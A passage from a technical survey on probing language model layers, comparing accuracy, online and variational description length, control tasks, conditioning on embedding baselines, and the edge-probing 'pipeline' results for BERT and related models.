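At layer 0, probes are more accurate on the control task's random tags (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%), but the random tags have a longer code (267 kilobits compared with 163). Voita and Titov conclude that "MDL [minimum description length] is correct, accuracy is not". They count accuracy as wrong in the eight of ten settings where it is higher on the control task.

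But that accuracy is valid. A layer 0 vector identifies the word, which is all a probe needs to predict the random tag. A probe on layer 0 can do no better than guess the more likely real tag for a word like "run", which can be a noun or a verb. The random tags are therefore more predictable from these vectors, if a probe has enough data and capacity to learn them. They also take more effort to learn, which the codelength reflects.

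The amount of data can affect which task has the shorter code. Suppose the real tags take 20 kilobits to learn and then 0.15 bits per token because some words are ambiguous, while the random tags take 250 kilobits to learn and nothing afterwards. For 950,000 tokens, these invented numbers give totals of about 162 and 250 kilobits, close to the measured ones. If the vocabulary stays fixed, the two codes are equally long at about 1.5 million tokens. Beyond that, the control task has the shorter code, so codelength would also be wrong by Voita and Titov's standard. In real text, new words would keep appearing, so it would take more tokens for the two codes to become equally long.

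In higher layers, word identity becomes harder for a probe to use, and the code for the control task grows from 267 to 612 kilobits. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in newer language models, though it depends on which vectors the probe receives. In the middle layers, probes identified 60–90% of lexemes from the residual stream but only about 20–40% from the attention output alone.

### Seven tasks and an untrained network

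In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the recurrent layers. The seven tasks included labelling parts of speech, named entities, coreference and relations between pairs of nouns. The probe was an MLP that received only the representations of the words in question.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" reports that the two codes agree and that ELMo's layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task. This is true of the variational code, but the online code ranks layer 2 first on two tasks. For named entities, the codelengths for layers 1 and 2 are 27 and 30 kilobits with the variational code but 27 and 26 with the online code. For relations, they are 8.0 and 8.4 kilobits with the variational code but 8.8 and 8.6 with the online code. Accuracy is also higher at layer 2 on both tasks.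 The differences are small and may be noise, but they change the nominal peak layer. On coreference, the variational code is slightly longer for the trained layer 2 (56.8 kilobits) than for the untrained one (54.3), while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained layer (55 kilobits, compared with 65).

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations* cites earlier work by Blier and Ollivier in which the variational code was often much longer than the online one. Voita and Titov found variational codes about as short as their online ones, and they speculate that the particular variational method used in the earlier work may explain the difference. If the two codes give different results for a layer, the reason may be that one of them is a poor estimate of the shortest possible code.

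The untrained network also shows how much of a curve can come from the architecture. For parts of speech, the variational code is 483 kilobits long at layer 0. At layer 1 it drops to 209 kilobits in the trained model and 273 in the untrained one. About three quarters of the drop therefore occurs without training the recurrent layers, probably because even random weights mix in some information about neighbouring words. The untrained network's two recurrent layers have the same codelength on parts of speech and nearly the same on the other tasks, so a difference between ELMo's two layers is better evidence of training than the drop from layer 0 to layer 1.

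### What the choice of probe still decides

Voita and Titov write that their method requires no manual search for probe settings. That seems fair for the real part-of-speech task and the ten settings they tried. But they tested only MLPs with ReLU units, not a linear probe, and even the smallest MLP had more capacity than the task requires.

In the four-sign model from earlier, where the label is the product of four signs, a linear probe can't get below one bit per label at layers 0 and 1. At those layers, its online code would be no shorter than sending the labels directly, however many labels Alice sent. A degree-4 polynomial probe would eventually learn the product at layer 0, and after that each label would take almost no bits to send. The onset would again appear at different layers for the two probes. Description length penalizes complexity within a probe family, but the result still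 depends on which family the researcher chooses.

The variational code also depends on the prior. In the single-weight example, encoding a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits if the prior's standard deviation is 1, but 5.9 bits if it is 10. A prior that favours small weights makes a layer look worse if its probes need large weights, and they may need them only because the layer's vectors are short.

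### How many labels?

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, identify a more serious problem, which is that both the usual probing score and the online codelength can rank two layers differently depending on how many labels the researcher has. Both measures can be read from a curve of the probe's loss on new data against the number of labels it was trained on. The usual score is one point on this curve, and the online codelength is approximately the area under it, up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two layers cross, the ranking under either measure can change with the number of labels.

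Whitney and colleagues give an example with parity, where the input is a string of d random bits and the label is whether a fixed subset of them contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is wrong some of the time, and the other is the raw string. A probe on the noisy label does well immediately but never improves. On the raw string, the probe can only guess at first, but once it has enough examples it can find the subset by solving a system of equations, and it makes no mistakes after that.

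With 100 bits and a 10% error rate, each example adds 0.469 bits to the noisy label's code. An ideal learner on the raw string needs 100 bits in total, after which further examples add nothing. The noisy label therefore has the shorter code up to 213 examples, after which the raw string does.

Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ELMo, using Voita and Titov's code and the same two-layer MLP to probe for parts of speech. They measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

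| Training labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Loss per label | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Loss per label | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Layer 0, the word vectors, has the shortest code when the probe is trained on 461 labels, but layer 1 has the shortest with 474,838 labels, and layer 0 then has the longest by a wide margin. The model and the kind of probe are the same in both cases. The stability that Voita and Titov found across probe sizes therefore doesn't extend to dataset sizes, and many probing datasets are closer in size to the smaller of these two.

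To remove this dependence, Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss ε and count only the loss above it:

surplus description length = sum over n of max(0, L(n) − ε)

Here L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n labels. Assuming that more labels never make the probe worse, further data doesn't change the sum once the probe reaches the target. In the example with layers A and B, a target of 0.1 bits gives 170 and 370 bits, the same as subtracting the final loss. In ELMo, with a target of 0.1 nats, layer 1 has a surplus of 2,765 nats and layer 2 has 7,070. Layer 0 never reaches the target, so the method gives only a lower bound of 40,883 nats. With 461 labels, no layer reaches the target, which shows that there isn't enough data to compare the layers.

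I think this clearly improves on plain codelength, although the target is now another choice. With a target of 0.2 nats, layer 0 would also succeed, much as lowering an accuracy threshold lets an earlier layer count as the onset. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure still depends on the probe's architecture and training settings. Plotting the loss against the number of labels for each layer would show whether the curves cross.

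### Description length in newer layer curves

Researchers still use the online code to compare layers. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied it to 396,347 short biographies labeled with each person's gender. Their models included two sizes of BERT, the similar model RoBERTa, and JINA, which people use to search documents. At each layer, they also probed a copy of the model with random weights.

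In all the models, the labels became less compressible with depth until close to the last layers, then more compressible again, and they compressed best at the last layer. Near the low point, they compressed better with the random copy than with the trained model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret this pattern as two phases, in which the model first suppresses gender information and then reconstructs it.

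The random baseline makes the curve more informative, since a layer that does worse than its untrained copy is clearly making gender harder for the probe to learn. Saying that the layer "suppresses" gender is a stronger claim, because the layer can preserve all the words like "she" and "his" that fill biographies, but in a form that the probe needs more examples to use. As the injectivity results suggest, a low score is weak evidence that the information is gone.

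Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, applied a version of the online code to Chronos-Bolt, a transformer that forecasts time series. They gave the model pure sine waves and trained linear probes on seven tasks, each of which was to tell whether the frequency was above or below a threshold. They report the space saving, 1 − L/L_uniform, which would be 0.73 for layer A and 0.53 for layer B in the example above.

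The saving was close to 1 after each of the four decoder blocks and lower at the output layer, especially for tasks at low frequencies. Accuracy at the output layer ranged from 86% to 99.5%. The drop at the output is clear, but we can't identify which block makes frequency available, because frequency was already almost perfectly compressible after the first block probed. Counting bits can separate layers with similar accuracies, but not if the task is so easy that the probe learns it almost at once from every layer.

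Unlike Voita and Titov, Pagani and colleagues searched for the probe settings that gave the shortest code, running 100 trials with different learning rates, batch sizes and other options. This is legitimate as long as Alice's message to Bob includes which of the 100 settings she used, which adds only about 7 bits.

Pagani and colleagues ran a control in which each example had its own random label. The control codes were no shorter than the uniform code, and they take this as confirmation that the probe is selective. But no probe can predict such labels for new examples, and the online code scores only new examples. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of control with accuracy, and notes that control accuracy stays at chance by construction and doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Both a linear probe and one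 large enough to memorise a tag for every word in the Penn Treebank would pass this test.

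## What a layer adds beyond the word itself

A probe can predict most part-of-speech tags from the word alone, so it can score well at a layer that contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. To allow for this, researchers often compare each layer with a baseline that identifies the word but not its context, such as the model's embedding layer (layer 0). *How Much is Left?* (2026) makes this comparison for linear probes that predict how many tokens a model still has to write. For the language model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, the probes' error is high in the early layers, falls mostly in the middle third and levels off at around 80 tokens. The probe on the embedding layer does far worse than a probe on all the layers together, so the current token alone cannot explain the result.

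### Subtracting the baseline or including it

There are two ways to compare a representation R with a baseline B. Subtraction trains one probe on each and takes the difference. Conditioning gives the probe both together and asks how much R improves on B:

subtraction = score(R) − score(B)

conditioning = score(B and R together) − score(B)

The baseline scores the same at every layer, so subtracting it can't move the peak or the largest gain, just as subtracting a flat control curve can't. Conditioning on the baseline instead can change the curve's shape.

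A layer can supply exactly the information that the word lacks and still give a probe a higher loss than the word does. Suppose every token is a noun or a verb, equally often. For 90% of tokens, the word form determines the tag. The other 10% are words like "love" that are equally likely to be either. The word leaves one bit of uncertainty about one token in ten, so a probe on the word alone has an average loss of 0.1 bits. Now take a layer that encodes the tag only for the ambiguous words and is zero for all others. A probe on this layer has to guess the tag for 90% of tokens, so its average loss is 0.9 bits.

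| What the layer encodes | Loss, layer alone | Loss, word and layer | Subtraction | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tags that the word settles | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the tags that the word leaves open | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| All the tags | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Subtracting the baseline's score puts the layer that resolves every ambiguous word 0.8 bits below the baseline. Conditioning on the word gives this layer the same score as one that encodes all the tags, because the probe can get the remaining tags from the word.

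The gap between the two measures has a meaning of its own:

conditioning − subtraction = loss(R) − loss(B and R together)

A probe on the layer can also receive the word itself. The resulting improvement measures how much of the word's information about the tag the probe can no longer get from the layer alone.

### Conditional V-information

Hewitt and colleagues introduced conditioning as a probing method and extended V-information, the reduction in loss available to a limited probe family V, to cover it. The conditional V-information from R to a label Y, given B, is

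I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Here H_V(Y | B, R) is the lowest average loss that probes in V can approach when they receive both inputs. To estimate it at one layer, the researcher does the following:

1. Join each token's baseline vector and its vector at the chosen layer into one vector of twice the length.
2. Train a probe on these joined vectors.
3. Train a second probe of the same kind on the baseline vector joined to a vector of zeros. Any constant would do in place of the zeros.
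4. Subtract the first probe's held-out loss from the second's.

As with ordinary V-information, the family must allow a probe to ignore any of its inputs. A linear probe can do this by giving an input zero weight, and so can an MLP with a trainable first layer. An MLP whose first layer has fixed random weights can't, because that layer has already mixed the inputs.

Conditioning isn't tied to one kind of score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that it could also work with description length.

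### ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo and to RoBERTa-base, which has twelve transformer layers. They trained linear probes for five properties: coarse part of speech (17 tags), fine part of speech, the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, named entities, and the sentiment of a sentence. Layer 0 was the baseline in both models. These are the results for ELMo's two recurrent layers, in bits:

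| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditioning, layer 1 | Conditioning, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity and accuracy ranked layers 1 and 2 differently. They suggested that layer 1 might be more accurate on parts of speech only because words are easier to identify there, and left the question open. When every probe receives the word, layer 1's lead on coarse tags halves, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, but doesn't reverse. Word identity therefore explains part of the lead, and the case for preferring layer 2 looks weaker than it did from selectivity alone.

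The effect is larger in RoBERTa. The losses that Hewitt and colleagues publish for every layer give these curves for coarse part of speech, in bits:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.191 | 0.217 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.198 | 0.182 | 0.175 |
| Conditioning | 0.194 | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 0.219 |
| Improvement from adding the word | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.045 |

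(The last row can differ by 0.001 from the gap between the other two, because the baseline's loss came out slightly differently in the two sets of probes.)

Measured by subtraction, part-of-speech information peaks at layer 4 and then declines by 0.044 bits. Measured by conditioning, it peaks at layer 8 and then declines by 0.008 bits. The results differ because also giving the probe the word hardly helps at layer 4 but helps about six times as much at layer 12 (last row). The information that fades in the upper layers is mostly information that layer 0 already had, while information that depends on context stays available almost to the top.

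The peak's move from layer 4 to layer 8 matters much less than the disappearance of the decline. The conditional values for layers 3 to 11 all lie between 0.224 and 0.227 bits, and the probes aren't accurate enough to rank layers that close together. For example, on sentiment at layer 4, the loss is 0.545 bits with the layer alone and 0.549 with layer 0 added, although an extra input can never raise the lowest achievable loss. The start of the curve also hardly changes. Both measures exceed 80% of their peak at layer 1, so a threshold at half the peak would put the onset at the same layer for both.

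Conditioning changes the other properties less:

| Property | Peak layer, subtraction | Fall from peak to layer 12 | Peak layer, conditioning | Fall from peak to layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 4 | 0.044 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Fine part of speech | 4 | 0.050 | 5, 8 and 9 (tied) | 0.007 |
| Dependency relation | 4 | 0.119 | 4 | 0.089 |
| Named entities | 4 to 6 (tied) | 0.024 | 5 | 0.022 |
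| Sentiment | 7 | 0.121 | 7 | 0.112 |

For named entities and sentiment, the decline remains even after adding layer 0 back. The information that becomes harder to extract in the upper layers is therefore information that a linear probe couldn't get from the embeddings.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that part of speech is accessible at deeper layers than people had thought. That is true of a probe that also has the embedding. With it, accuracy on coarse tags is 97.7% from layer 4 to layer 11 and 97.5% at layer 12. But the model's later layers receive only the running sum, and the accuracy of a linear probe restricted to that sum falls from 97.6% at layer 4 to 96.9% at layer 12. The subtraction curve is therefore still the relevant one for judging how easily part of speech can be read from layer 12 alone.

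### Control functions

A year earlier, Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a related baseline, the control function. It takes the representation and returns something less informative. Their control functions identify the word behind a vector and look up a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. They define the gain as

gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R))

where c is the control function. This looks like subtraction, but it is also conditional mutual information. Because c(R) is computed from R, someone who already has R learns nothing new from c(R), and the gain therefore equals I(Y; R | c(R)).

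Subtracting and conditioning give the same answer for an unlimited probe. They differ for a linear probe because it may be unable to recover the word, even when the vector still identifies that word. Because of this difference, Hewitt and colleagues class the control-function method, which trains separate probes on R and c(R), as baseline subtraction in practice.

The true gain can't be negative, but its estimate can:

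estimated gain = true gain + D_c − D_R

D_R and D_c are the probes' errors on the representation and on the control. If the probe finds the control easier to learn from, the estimate can fall below zero. Pimentel and colleagues measured gains for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using two controls. One looks up a fastText vector, and the other uses a one-hot vector, which only marks which word it is. Here are four of the languages, with part-of-speech losses and gains in bits:

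| Language | Training tokens | BERT loss | fastText loss | Gain over fastText | One-hot loss | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.99 |

BERT beats fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages but beats the one-hot control in all of them. If each word has its own fastText vector, both controls identify the same word, so an ideal probe would have the same loss on either. In Tamil, the measured losses differ by 1.1 bits. The one-hot probe has to learn each word's usual tag from a few thousand examples, whereas fastText has already placed similar words near one another. The amount BERT seems to add beyond the word therefore depends heavily on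 how the baseline represents the word.

Grammatical relations depend more on context, and BERT beats fastText on them in every language, with gains ranging from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about perfect probes implies, though, that the true gain is a property of language, not of BERT.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control functions and control tasks are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. They write each criterion as an information term plus the difference between two probe errors, and show that the criteria differ only by terms that don't affect which probe is chosen. The argument requires perfect randomisation, which for a control function means that the control vector contains no information about the real label. Pimentel and colleagues' controls are far from meeting this condition. In English, the one-hot control alone reduces the uncertainty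 about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.64.

In their experiments, the two criteria lead to the same broad advice. On multilingual BERT, fairly small probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units and a little weight decay do well on both, and stopping training too early worsens both. But the rank correlations between the criteria are too weak to treat them as interchangeable for individual probe settings. They also behave differently across layers, because a control task can be easier at one layer than at another, while a control function that returns a fixed vector for each word gives the same baseline at every layer.

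### A floor and a ceiling

A gain over a baseline still has no natural scale. A gain of 0.2 may be nearly everything that the input allows or only a small part of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a score between two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from some restricted information O, such as the spelling of a name, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input I. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom. For a numerical target scored by R², the share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

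U = (R²_probe − R²_floor) / (R²_ceiling − R²_floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies' estimates of one effect. Each model receives the studies' estimates and their sampling variances, σᵢ². It doesn't receive the heterogeneity τ², the variation in the true effect between studies, which is needed to weight the studies correctly. The probe's main target is the logarithm of the total weight, log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The floor uses only the sampling variances, while the ceiling uses both the variances and the estimates. Both can be calculated exactly because Garg generated the data.

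Garg then moved the largest model, with about 794,000 parameters, to data in which sampling noise dominates:

| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of total weight | Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Log of total weight | Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |
| Heterogeneity τ² | Original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Heterogeneity τ² | Shifted | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 85% |

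The raw scores and the ceilings both fall sharply, and the probe recovers about the same share of the headroom as before. Garg concludes that the data became less informative and the representation did not get worse. Conditioning on the sampling variances would have suggested that the representation did get worse, since with linear probes the conditional gain for the total weight drops from 0.58 to 0.31.

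That conclusion covers only the two probed quantities, not the model's overall performance. The model's prediction error was twelve times as high on the shifted data as on the original data. The shifted data are harder for any method, but the model's error also rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a reference method that knows τ². Some of that rise may occur because knowing τ² helps more when it is hard to infer.

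The floor and ceiling in the formula depend on the input and the target, not on the layer. U therefore only shifts and stretches the raw layer curve, and the peak and the largest gain stay at the same layers. The method is useful for comparing datasets or judging whether any layer scores above the floor. It could change the ranking of layers only if the probe received O together with the representation. Garg also defines that version, as the conditional gain divided by the headroom.

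Garg also re-examined several published probing results, including some from Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Players place discs on the board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The restricted information here records who placed a disc on each square and when, but ignores all flips. The layers are the ones where the probes did best on separate selection data. Linear probes gave these accuracies, in percent:

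| Label for each square | Layer | Placement summary alone | Layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 5 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 |
| Current player's, opponent's or empty | 6 | 80.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 |

With black and white labels, a linear probe gains nothing from layer 5 beyond what the placement summary provides. When the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, layer 6 adds about 18 points. A nonlinear probe does gain from layer 5, reading black and white with 89% accuracy, which closes 45% of the gap between the 80% floor (set by the best of several classifiers) and a perfect score.

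The probes that Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2024 for places and dates come from a layer 60% of the way through Llama-2. A classifier that sees only short letter sequences from the names of places around the world predicts their coordinates with an R² of 0.61. The probes score 0.88 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on the 70-billion one, well above this floor. For places within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the probes score 0.22 and 0.36, so these scores are no evidence of a map of the city. (Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for these probes and set it to 1.)

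Two other re-examinations compare probes with classifiers that use only the wording, but they don't compare layers. Probes trained to tell whether number comparisons are true can do the same for Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a wording-only classifier is at chance. But in role-played conversations, wording alone predicts the user's age, gender, education and economic status with 92–98% accuracy, as well as probes on the model do. The conversations were written to reveal those attributes, so this result doesn't rule out that the model represents them.

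### Which probe and which baseline?

Conditioning on the embedding doesn't remove the dependence on the probe family. Suppose the label is again whether two signs, x₁ and x₂, match. In one model, the embedding contains both signs and the next layer computes their product. In another, the embedding contains x₁ and the next layer's vector contains only x₂, which it got from a neighbouring word. The layer's conditional V-information, in bits, is:

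| Embedding | Next layer | Linear probe | Degree-2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₂ | 0 | 1 |

In the first model, the layer only recodes what the word already determined, but the linear probe's conditional score counts this as new information. In the second, the layer adds exactly the context that the label requires, but a linear probe can't multiply that context by the sign in the embedding. A more powerful probe can therefore raise or lower a conditional score.

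The same caution applies to RoBERTa, where some of the 0.194 bits that layer 1 adds for part of speech may be information about the word that a linear probe couldn't extract from layer 0. Repeating the comparison with an MLP probe would help show how much. Garg's ceilings have a similar problem when they have to be estimated. In the meta-analysis experiment, a linear ceiling for the total weight is 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82, and a linear probe recovers 95% of that lower ceiling.

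The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Layer 0 excludes the neighbouring words, so any information a layer brings in from them counts as added by that layer, even if training played no part. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, words could be tagged more accurately from the first recurrent layer than from the word vectors, and that layer would probably still appear to add information after conditioning on the word vectors. A baseline that included the neighbouring words would test for something closer to syntax. Other researchers want to know what a layer adds to the one before it, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains its probes on the change each layer makes to the vector.

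Garg recommends stating the baseline before looking at probe scores and, if no single baseline is obvious, reporting a series of baselines, each with more information than the last. On Othello-GPT's black and white discs, the nonlinear probe at layer 5 recovers 72% of the headroom above a baseline that uses only the move number and the square's position. Adding the last four moves to the baseline lowers this to 68%, and adding the full record of who placed which disc lowers it to 45%.

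## How probes and summary measures move a claimed boundary

The best-known claim about what happens at each layer comes from Tenney and colleagues, who concluded that BERT represents the steps of a traditional language-processing system in their usual order: parts of speech, sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this the pipeline hypothesis and describes it as early and influential. In 2025, Li and Subramani still wrote that extensive work had established a similar order.

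The hypothesis is that the tasks happen in a particular order and that each belongs to particular layers. People also often take it to mean that each task happens within a few layers. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

### The edge probe

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, in which a probe predicts a label for one or two spans of a sentence. For coreference, the spans might be "Disney" and "it", and the label indicates whether they refer to the same thing. The probe receives only the vectors of the tokens inside the spans, so it depends on BERT for any information about the rest of the sentence.

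Li and colleagues, who later reused this probe on GPT-2, describe how it works:

1. Mix each token's vectors from all the layers into one vector.
2. Reduce the mixed vector to 256 numbers with a linear map.
3. Combine the tokens of each span in a weighted average. The probe learns how to weight the tokens.
4. Join the two spans' vectors, if there are two, and pass the result to an MLP, which predicts the label.

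The mixed vector of token i is

hᵢ = γ × (sum over ℓ from 0 to L of s_ℓ hᵢ^(ℓ))

where hᵢ^(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ and γ is a scaling factor. The mixing weights s_ℓ come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one. The probe learns one set of weights for each task.

Tenney and colleagues derived two summary measures from this probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by the mixing weights:

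centre of gravity = sum over ℓ from 0 to L of ℓ × s_ℓ

The other measure uses their cumulative probes, each of which receives one layer and all the layers below it. Layer ℓ's gain, Δ_ℓ, is the score with layers 0 to ℓ minus the score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = (sum over ℓ from 1 to L of ℓ × Δ_ℓ) / (sum over ℓ from 1 to L of Δ_ℓ)

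The sums start at layer 1, so examples that the probe gets right from the embeddings alone don't count toward the expected layer. Tenney and colleagues report that 89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct at layer 0, so the expected layer for parts of speech describes a small minority of words.

The expected layer can fall on a layer that adds nothing to the score, and a small drop in score near the top of the model can move it towards the bottom. In a hypothetical 12-layer model, layer 1 adds 8 points, layer 11 adds 2, and the other layers add nothing. The expected layer is (8 × 1 + 2 × 11) / 10 = 3, although layer 3 contributes nothing. If adding layer 12 makes the probe overfit and lose a point, the expected layer becomes (30 − 12) / 9 = 2. Tenney and colleagues saw such drops, particularly in the last one or two layers.

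### Two locations in one model

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the gains are mostly highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights for the same tasks concentrate in layers 9 to 20.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics and needs later layers only for difficult examples. The highest mixing weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. The gains show how many layers a probe needs, while the weights show which layers it relies on when it has all of them. A researcher could reasonably use either to locate where BERT handles syntax.

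Both measures put five tasks in the same order: parts of speech, constituents (phrases), dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Named entities, such as people and organisations, fit this order less well. The probe labels many of them correctly from layer 1, which gives them a low expected layer, but their mixing weights are slightly larger for the high layers. The paper's abstract nevertheless places named entities between parsing and semantic roles.

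A task can also have a high average because it is spread across many layers, rather than concentrated in the late ones. If all 24 layers of BERT-large contributed equal gains, the expected layer would be 12.5, and equal mixing weights would give a centre of gravity of 12. Tenney and colleagues found something close to this for two of their most semantic tasks, classifying the relation between two nouns and predicting properties of a participant in an event. In both, the mixing weights are nearly uniform and the gains continue across nearly all the layers. The averages therefore fall near the middle of the model, even though the middle layers have no special role in these tasks.

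Mixing weights can also mislead because a layer's contribution to the mix depends on the length of its vectors as well as on its weight, as Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. If two layers hold the same information but one has vectors half as long, that layer needs twice the weight to contribute equally. In XLNet, a relative of BERT, the embeddings are much shorter than the vectors at other layers. An earlier study had found large weights on these embeddings and concluded that XLNet relies on them heavily for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the probe was only compensating for the embeddings' short length. The problem is smaller in BERT, whose vectors have similar lengths at all layers.

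Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately with the online code and calculated its compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code. They then computed a centre of gravity using these compression values in place of the mixing weights. All three models they compared have 12 layers. Across five tasks, information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA than in BERT. They suggest that the training task explains the difference. BERT and XLNet have to recover words at the top layers, whereas ELECTRA has to detect replaced words, which requires more context.

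The two versions of the centre of gravity aren't comparable in size. Compression is about 1 even at a layer with no information, so every layer gets some weight, which pulls the average towards the middle. If compression is 10 at layers 0 to 6 and 15 at layers 7 to 12, the centre of gravity is 6.7, compared with 6 for a flat curve. A large change in the curve can therefore move the centre of gravity by less than one layer.

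### Where information is highest and where it grows

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) argue in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* that a pipeline claim should be about where information first appears. In a hand-built pipeline, part-of-speech tagging happens at the stage that adds the tags, even if later stages also receive them. The peak layer, where the most information is available, may come much later than the layer where the information first appears.

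They compared four measures. Two are global, meaning that they compare layer i with layer 0, and two are local, meaning that they compare it with the layer before. Each pair consists of a subtraction measure and a conditioning measure, both based on accuracy. The local ones are:

local subtraction = acc(Rᵢ) − acc(Rᵢ₋₁)

local conditioning = acc(Rᵢ and Rᵢ₋₁ together) − acc(Rᵢ₋₁)

Kunz and Kuhlmann trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. One pair of tasks was to find a word's syntactic parent, the word it depends on, and its grandparent, the parent's own parent. For the other pair, they probed for parts of speech and separated words that had their most frequent tag from words that had a rarer one. They expected grandparents to come later than parents and rarer tags later than frequent ones. These are the layers with the highest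 value of each measure, averaged over the seven models:

| Measure | Parent | Grandparent | Most frequent tag | Rarer tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global subtraction | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Global conditioning | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Local subtraction | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Local conditioning | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Switching from a global to a local measure shifts the syntactic tasks by four or five layers out of twelve. It also reverses the order of rarer and more frequent part-of-speech tags. By both global measures, rarer tags peak later than frequent ones, but their largest gain comes about a layer earlier than that of frequent tags. By local conditioning, the rarer tags come first in four models and tie with the frequent ones in three.

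Even the expected order, in which parents peak before grandparents, does not hold consistently across individual models. Measured by global subtraction, grandparents peak later than parents in three models, earlier in one, and at the same layer in the other three. The Czech model, where parents peak at layer 5 and grandparents at layer 8, accounts for most of the difference between the averages.

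A single maximum leaves out most of the curve, so Kunz and Kuhlmann also calculated each layer's share of the total gain, after setting negative values of local conditioning to zero. On average, the first three layers contribute 67% of the gain for parents and 61% for grandparents, which supports the expected order. Layer 1 contributes 35% of the gain for rarer tags and 24% for frequent ones, again the opposite of the expected order, but the first three layers together contribute almost equal shares, 77% and 76%. None of these comparisons has the same result in all seven models.

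The reversal for parts of speech is understandable. A probe on layer 0 already gets most of the frequent tags right, so the later gains are small, and noise can easily determine which gain is largest. Rarer tags depend on context, which first becomes available at layer 1.

Kunz and Kuhlmann take the large early gains to mean that the most useful features are surprisingly shallow. But as with conditioning on layer 0, part of the gain at layer 1 may come from the architecture alone, which limits what a local measure can show about learning. Probing a copy of each BERT model with random weights would show how much of the early gain comes from training.

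### The order under other models and probes

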